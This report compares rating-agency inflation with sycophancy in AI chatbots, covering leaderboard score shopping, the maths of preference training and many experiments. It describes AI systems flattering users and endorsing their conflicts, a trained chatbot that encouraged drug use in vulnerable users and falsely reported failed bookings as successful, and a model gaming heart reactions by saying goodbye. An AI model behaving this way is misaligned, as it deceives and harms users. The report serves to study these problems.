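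Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. A developer who publishes only the best of several scores will therefore tend to publish one that is too high, as with credit ratings. The researchers entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names to demonstrate this. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

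Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical models were within each other's margins of error. The gap between the larger pair is wider than either model's margin, but the two ranges overlap, so the gap may also be partly due to luck. But Arena's reply doesn't answer the criticism, because shopping exploits errors within the margin.

The size of the advantage is more open to dispute. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

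The Cohere scores, which had margins of error of about plus or minus 20 points, suggest a figure in between for models with fewer votes. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to pass a few rivals on a crowded leaderboard, but it would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

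Variants usually differ, so testing several gives the developer more than a lucky score. Arena regards this as a benefit because private tests help companies find their best models. But "best" here means most popular with voters, and new votes can't correct for something that voters consistently like. OpenAI chose HH in much the same way.

Meta went further than choosing between variants by first listing a Llama 4 model customised for human preference, which differed from the one it released for download. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would update its own policies. Banks had similarly used the rating agencies' software to redesign a CDO until it got the grade they wanted.

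### Why one case is shopping and the other inflation

When a developer hides its weaker scores, voters still judge the twenty-seventh variant by the same standard as the first. The published score misleads because of what the developer leaves out. This is rating shopping, except that a bank gets several opinions of one security, while a developer usually gets one crowd's opinion of several models. Only Cohere's identical pair matches the bank's case exactly, because both scores were for the same model.

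In April 2025, the evaluator itself changed. GPT-4o judged people's plans and ideas more favourably than before, and users didn't have to collect several answers to get a favourable one. This is inflation, and it most resembles an agency catering to its clients, because training on approval probably contributed to it. Publishing every private score would largely fix the problem on Arena, but similar disclosure for GPT-4o would only have shown that all its replies about the soggy cereal café were too favourable.

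### Learning from other people's votes

Arena also gives developers material for training. Its *How It Works* page says that it shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models. Its *FAQ* says that it first removes details that could identify people, which protects voters' privacy but doesn't correct for votes that reward flattery.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data from Arena's contests up to April 2025 and Google 19.2 per cent. Models that anyone can download together received 38.6 per cent. Arena had complained that an earlier version of this estimate left out many such models, and put their share at 40.9 per cent, which is close to the revised figure.

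To measure how much the data helps, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but with different shares of examples from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
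|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled while its general knowledge, if anything, fell slightly. This may be partly because visitors repeat questions. About 7.3 per cent of the questions that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the wins on ArenaHard. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard, although ArenaHard's results usually track it closely. It also doesn't test for flattery, since a model could have won by learning the format or subjects that visitors like.

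### Arena's rules and its customers

Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. They also wanted Arena to treat models equally by choosing which ones to show voters based on how uncertain their scores are, retiring commercial and downloadable models at equal rates, and announcing every retirement. They had found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, while its official list of retired models had only 47.

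Arena denied favouring any developer. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere itself in early 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was not clear enough.

Arena has since addressed the effect of luck on the scores of privately tested models, but not the secrecy of the tests. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously, until enough people had voted on the public version. The same month, it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. But the public leaderboard still shows only models that their developers decide to release, so outsiders can't count the discarded scores. In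 2009 the SEC proposed requiring that kind of disclosure for preliminary credit ratings, but it never adopted the proposal.

Arena has become a business partly funded by the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 these were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. The arrangement is close to issuer-pays because, although customers can't buy votes, Arena decides which models to show, which votes to discard and when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues' data end before the paid service began, so they can't show whether customers get better treatment.

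In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) had warned about firms that both rank models and sell training data to their developers, and suggested that such firms publish their financial ties. They also simulated two of these firms, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. Each wrote answers to train its own copy of a small model, then judged both copies. GPT-4o preferred its own copy 51 per cent of the time, but Claude preferred GPT-4o's copy only 39 per cent. On an Arena-style scale, changing the judge moved the same model's score by 44 points, though no one intended to favour a client. AI judges may favour familiar answers more than people do. The result also applies better to data companies such as Scale AI than to Arena, whose voters don't write training examples for its customers.

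Arena has also started to measure things other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. Most of these signs still measure user approval, though after the user has seen more of the work. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion". If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, a user who believes the report may well vote for it.

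## Experiments on whether user approval trains flattery

Suppose users compare an honest answer with a flattering one, and 60 per cent of them prefer the flattery. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the flattering answer higher by

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

Training can turn this modest lead into a very large change in behaviour. The usual objective, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, rewards a model for high scores but penalises it for moving away from its original probabilities. Let q be the chance of flattery before training, p the chance afterwards and Δ the flattering answer's lead in score. With only two possible answers, training looks for the p that maximises

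pΔ − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets, known as the KL divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(Δ/β).

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that flattered half the time would then flatter about 98 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for other values of β, with the same starting rate.

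| Users who prefer flattery | Flattery after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model flatters exactly as often as users prefer it to. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's taste. (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes the penalty as 1/β, so a β of 10 there means the same as 0.1 here.)

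These figures assume that the reward model is exact, that answers differ only in flattery, and that training reaches the optimum with no other reward. Developers usually stop earlier and also reward accuracy, so the real effect should be smaller. The effect also depends heavily on which answer users prefer. If 60 per cent preferred the honest one, flattery would, by the same calculation, fall from half of all replies to under 2 per cent.

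### What crowd-workers and reward models preferred in 2023

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for flattery in 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. This model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of a separate set of choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

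Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But if β is 0.1, a six-point advantage would raise flattery from 50 to about 92 per cent under the assumptions above.

The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

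Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction and were less reliable on hard misconceptions. The test measures how well people who do not hold a misconception can spot a persuasive falsehood without looking anything up. A user who already believes the falsehood, or would like to, might do worse.

As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed to it.

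### Advice about the user's own conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked people to rate advice about their own lives. In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to their 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

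People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher, and trusted it more. On a seven-point scale, they were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used written dilemmas and had similar results. Participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but flattery influenced both groups to a similar degree. Participants often described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair", so a developer looking at their approval would have seen no sign of a problem.

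The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did. The researchers also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts, each from a forum user whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

The experiments had no neutral adviser for comparison, so some of the preference for flattery may have been dislike of a chatbot that condemned the user. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral adviser hard to design. They asked participants whether they would return to the chatbot, but did not observe whether they did. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that people reward an adviser for taking their side, but do not test what happens when a developer trains a model on users' ratings.

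### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

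The experiments used four settings. In the first, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the second, users were undecided about a harmful action and asked for advice. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In the fourth, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see.

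Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The trained chatbot encouraged drug use, left out the drawbacks of dangerous plans and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, the chatbot often told the user that the booking had succeeded, because users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

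The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so training unsurprisingly produced it. In a more informative test, only 2 per cent of users in the drug-use setting rewarded encouragement to use drugs, while the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 per cent and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It told them apart using background details in the conversation, which described the 2 per cent as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. The result held even when the vulnerable users were not described as gullible.

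The formula at the start of this section helps to explain why being rare did not protect these users. It applies separately to each prompt, so if a prompt reveals that the user will reward encouragement, the preferences of the other 98 per cent have no effect on the best-scoring answer to that prompt. Training on users' own approval gives the model information about the person who will judge its answer. Training on the ratings of paid crowd-workers usually provides less opportunity to tailor answers to the judge, because the model has no such information about them.

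Adding conventional safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of it. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

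Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. A developer relying on those tests could have released the model without noticing the problem.

These experiments can't show how many real users would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues argue that the number need not be large, and the 2 per cent result supports this if the chatbot can recognise these users from what they write.

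### Heart reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on approval from real users and then tested it on real users. Meta's chatbot lets people add a heart to a message, which they did for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train Llama 3 70B.

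Researchers made three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users whom Meta had assigned to it at random.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
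| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Under the formula for reward models, a helpfulness score 0.25 lower corresponds to winning about 44 per cent of comparisons instead of 50, which is a noticeable loss. This score comes from a model of expert raters' preferences, so it is not a direct measure of accuracy either.

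The rise in "bye" clearly shows that training on a sign of satisfaction can produce the sign without the satisfaction. People tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The new versions said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing.

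Han and colleagues also found that the new versions had a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

The Meta experiment did not measure sycophancy, and neither a cheerful tone nor a goodbye is flattery in itself. But a reward that depends strongly on tone and hardly at all on truth does not favor an honest answer over a false one that sounds warmer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on live user approval can change a model in ways users did not intend, but weaker evidence that it produces flattery.

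### Sycophancy before preference training

If approval were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy of each model from every stage of training. The models had three to eight billion parameters.

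Three tests measured sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more of it. The rebuttal test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. The opinion test described a user's background and beliefs, then measured how often the model sided with that user when choosing between two answers. The advice test measured habits such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful assumptions.

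| Test and model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Rebuttal, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rebuttal, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
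| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was only about +0.3 points. The largest increase, for Tülu 3 on the opinion test, roughly doubled the odds of a sycophantic answer, far less than the 58-fold rise in the opening example.

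Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's opinion score, also did not come from training on approval. It came in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. It is not obvious why this should make a model agree with users' opinions, but the result means that replacing approval with an objective reward does not automatically prevent sycophancy.

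Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity in each model that distinguished agreement with a user from disagreement, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from supervised fine-tuning. This measure is less convincing for OLMo 3, because artificially strengthening the pattern hardly made its answers more sycophantic.

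The study seriously weakens the common claim that sycophancy begins mainly in preference training. It also suggests that developers' choice of example conversations matters more than many accounts imply. If the examples already teach a model to validate its users, changing only preference training will leave much of the problem in place.

Human preferences may still encourage sycophancy. Frontier models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, so the new models could have picked up some of their sycophancy from earlier preferences through those examples. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this. They also found that preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than rejected ones in all three models' data, so the preferences did push towards sycophancy. Some opinion scores were already above 80 or 90 per cent, which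 left little room for an increase.

These models also did not learn from live approval by the people they advised, and had no reward like the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. They learned from fixed sets of comparisons, which do not grow as a model finds new ways to please people and usually contain little information about the person judging. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, simulated users rated new conversations after every round, and the chatbot could use what those users revealed about themselves.

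Han and colleagues trained on live approval without measuring sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy only in models that were not trained on live approval. Testing Meta's three versions for sycophancy would have nearly settled whether user approval trains flattery, because they differed only in how much weight the developers gave to users' heart reactions.

### How strongly human choices favour agreement

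Preference training could have had little effect in these models because people only slightly prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this preference in three datasets of human choices: hh-rlhf, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

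An AI judge rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer 28.4 per cent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 per cent of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in hh-rlhf and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

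Leaving out the ties makes these gaps easier to compare with the opening example. The more agreeable answer then won about 59 per cent of comparisons in Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The gaps look small, but in theory an average preference of this size could produce a lot of flattery.

But agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and many of the gaps appeared for valid claims. The more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated the claims by validity, which Sharma and colleagues' analysis had not done. They still found a gap of 23.4 points in favour of agreement when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable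 answer.

Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to live approval, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. The gap there also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for the least consequential claims to 16.3 for the most, which is worrying for anyone who wants to train an adviser on such votes. However, Arena's users and questions also differ from those in the other datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own questions. The researchers did not train a model on any of the three datasets.

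### Flattery without user approval

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on the judgements of AI systems. They had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some rewarded it. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

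The researchers then trained one copy of a small Llama model to score well under each set of instructions, and another to score well under instructions that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 training steps, models trained towards the desirable quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained towards the opposite. The first rate was higher in all 20 pairs, and the gap was still growing when training ended.

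The researchers had deliberately chosen qualities likely to encourage agreement. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that a developer can reward flattery without asking users for approval. Similarly, the NAIC's formula for mortgage bonds was lenient even though the firms estimating the losses had shown no sign of favouritism.

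A model can also become more sycophantic without any further training. The researchers gave 14 existing models the same questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to the match between the profile and the question.

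The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how often the effect occurs in practice. But many chatbots now store information about their users, and the change to GPT-4o's memory in April 2025 could have made the model more sycophantic even without the reward for thumbs-up clicks.

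## Where the comparison between raters and AI advisers holds and fails

The comparison between rating agencies and chatbots rests on a short argument:

1. The approval of a party with a stake in the verdict shapes the evaluator.
2. That party tends to prefer favourable verdicts.
3. No stronger force corrects the result.
4. Verdicts therefore drift upwards, until they are more favourable than the facts warrant.

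The argument allows for verdicts to rise and then level off. An agency may raise a rating by one notch and stop, because the harm to its reputation from adding a second would outweigh the extra fees.

### Does approval shape the evaluator?

There is good evidence that human evaluators are more lenient when the people they assess pay them. S&P's grades rose when issuers began to pay, and the same Gujarati audit firms reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them. Meta's experiment with heart reactions showed that training a chatbot on users' approval changes its behaviour. But the small open models that researchers followed through each stage of training developed most of their sycophancy before preference training began, so training on approval is only one of several causes.

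### Do users want favourable verdicts?

A borrower nearly always wants a higher credit rating, because it lowers the interest rate. But someone who asks an AI adviser about their plan for a café gains nothing from praise itself, and could lose $60,000 by believing it. Experiments on whether users want praise anyway have had mixed results.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first while staying respectful, told two others to flatter mildly or strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. The accuracy-first version also had the lowest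 satisfaction ratings. But neither flattering version did significantly better than the model with no special instructions, which was already quite sycophantic. The accuracy-first version may also have lost points for a colder tone, since the experiment did not separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

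Other results suggest that people's preference for agreement has limits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, chosen 40 per cent of the time, argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of the decision that person was thought to favour. However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some people may already have wanted what the adviser recommended.

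Most users seem to like feeling understood and dislike being contradicted, but don't want much more flattery than they already get. Their motive is weaker than a borrower's, but it may still be enough, because preference training can turn a modest majority preference into a large change in the model's behaviour. The preference also varies between people. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, users preferred agreeable answers more strongly when they had signalled that they were not open to disagreement.

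### Does anything stronger correct the result?

During the CDO boom, fees outweighed the concern for reputation that was supposed to keep rating agencies accurate. Chatbots face faster correction when their flattery is obvious, as OpenAI found in April 2025. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also describes users who noticed flattery and corrected for it by using the chatbot only for practical tasks. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more sycophantic than human ones and also more trustworthy. Neither kind of adviser changed participants' decisions about a donation.

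An inflated verdict does less harm if the person relying on it allows for the inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings, which was about one standard deviation, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would widen the gap.

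Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expected some flattery, discounted it and learned from the rest. Insurers did something similar when they demanded higher yields on privately rated bonds. In support of this explanation, the extra-sycophantic chatbot made choices converge much less, and so did the ordinary chatbot among people who seldom used AI. The result is reassuring about the average decision. But the chatbot usually wrote only about two sentences at a time, and few participants can have cared about these tasks as much as they would about their own café.

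Friends and family might also correct a flattering verdict, but flattery can make people less inclined to consult them. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough, and expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, but they weaken one of the few checks on advice that a person receives in private.

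### Four differences between a fee and a training signal

An issuer's fee tempts a rating agency's staff, but they can turn it down. Eric Kolchinsky refused a CDO at Moody's, and S&P's surveillance team kept making stricter estimates than the analysts who dealt with banks. Training, however, changes the AI evaluator itself, so a chatbot has no second team that still applies the old standard.

The chatbot may keep its knowledge, though. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions scored 53 or 54 per cent on a set of neutral exam questions. In another test, after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was still right 82 per cent of the time, the version with no special instructions 60 per cent and the strongly flattering one 9 per cent. A few instructions moved the same model between these extremes. If Lucas is right that S&P's analysts had forgotten how to judge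 credit, an agency's standards are harder to restore than a chatbot's accuracy.

Unlike an issuer with an inflated rating, which misleads investors, a user given an inflated AI verdict is often the one misled. The closest parallel in finance is a private letter rating on a bond held by an insurer. The insurer bears the loss if the bond fails, but the inflated rating at least lets it hold less capital. Most users have no regulator to satisfy and gain only a pleasant feeling, so a user who discovered the inflation would have good reason to find another adviser.

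A student, for example, gains nothing from keeping a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, describe tutoring as a setting with high trust and little verification. They tested two models on 360 misconceptions, with scripted students who cited their notes, begged not to be told they were wrong, or defended the mistake with advanced jargon. GPT-5.2 yielded more often to the notes and the begging than to the jargon, while the jargon often misled Claude Sonnet 4.5.

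Bonds default in public, and researchers can compare thousands of defaults with the original grades. Much of the advice that chatbots give never gets a comparable test, though some users say they check it themselves. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports a survey in which 90 per cent of those who used AI for medical information said they took steps to verify it, and 41 per cent said they consulted a health professional. These figures are self-reported, and someone planning a café has no equivalent of the doctor whom most people already see.

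It also matters which answers people check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as its advertising claims. The company gets no reward for agreement with the user. Well-informed advisers often give answers far from what the user already thinks, so if users check every answer equally often, a company with a less reliable chatbot should exaggerate how far its answers depart from the user's view. If users check surprising answers much more often, the company gains by moving some answers towards the user's view, because fewer users will check them.

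When the advertised standard is close to perfect, the company's best answer y approximately minimises

(chance of a check) × [v + (y − t)²],

where t is the chatbot's own best estimate and v measures how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a user expects the café to make $50,000 a year and the chatbot's best estimate is $30,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The chance of a check is 10 per cent, plus two percentage points for every $1,000 between the answer and the user's expectation. In units of $10,000, an honest answer scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An answer of $32,300 scores about 0.454 × 1.053 = 0.478, which is better for the company, so the chatbot shades its answer upwards by about $2,300.

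The model assumes that companies care about looking reliable and that users know how the chatbot slants its answers, but few real users know this. Still, auditors in Gujarat did something similar when they made up readings just under the legal limit, since an ordinary pass attracted little attention. If the model is right, removing approval from training would not remove every incentive to flatter.

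OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update for all users within days. A rating agency that tightens its standard alone may lose business to a rival, as Moody's chief executive complained in 2007. Developers have rivals too, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after customers complained about its less flattering successor. A developer can change the reward its model is trained on without asking anyone, but it still has to keep its users, so the difference from a rating agency is one of degree.

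Competition between chatbots could also give them different slants instead of making them all more flattering. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. Törnberg's team then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with 90 per cent coming from one party for the first copy and from the other party for the second. Depending on the model, the two copies then gave different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of new questions on which the parties disagree. Real audiences are probably much less lopsided than those in the simulation.

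### Code, a café, a quarrel and a lender

| Favourable verdict | Who relies on it | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| "This code works" | The user, and later anyone who uses the program | Running the code |
| "The café is a good investment" | The user, and anyone who shares the savings | The café's accounts, after a year or more |
| "You were right in the quarrel" | The user, though the absent person also bears the cost | The other person's side of the story |
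| "This business plan is sound", in a report for a lender | The lender | The lender's own analysis, or a default years later |

The comparison is weakest for code. If an AI adviser praises a program that doesn't work, the user finds out by running it, and AI developers can reward working code directly during training. User approval matters more for qualities that a quick run doesn't reveal, such as security.

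The café plan fits the argument much better. Even if the café failed, that would not prove the advice was bad, because sound businesses sometimes fail. Investors can detect inflated ratings by comparing many bonds of the same grade, but nobody keeps a similar record of the cafés a chatbot has praised.

In a quarrel, the missing evidence exists from the start, but the person who has it is not in the conversation. Naveed and Fain gave their models 1,591 pairs of stories, each describing one conflict from both sides. The model with no special instructions told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 24.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 19.4 per cent for the accuracy-first version and 62.7 per cent for the strongly flattering one. Some of these verdicts may be fair, since sometimes no one is at fault. But if each party consulted the chatbot alone, both could come away less willing to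 apologise.

The report for a lender is closest to an issuer-paid rating, because the user gains from a favourable verdict and the lender bears the loss if it is wrong. The user can also ask for several reports and show the lender only the best. But unlike investors in a CDO, the lender can easily give the same figures to another chatbot without mentioning the user's hopes. A sceptical lender can also ignore the report, because no regulation gives a chatbot's approval any value.

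### Predictions and the studies that test them

If users reward flattery because they can't judge quality, chatbots should flatter more where quality is hard to judge. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant test. It asked eight models 200 questions, had a scripted user push a particular answer three times, and counted how often the models had adopted that answer by the end.

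| Type of question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

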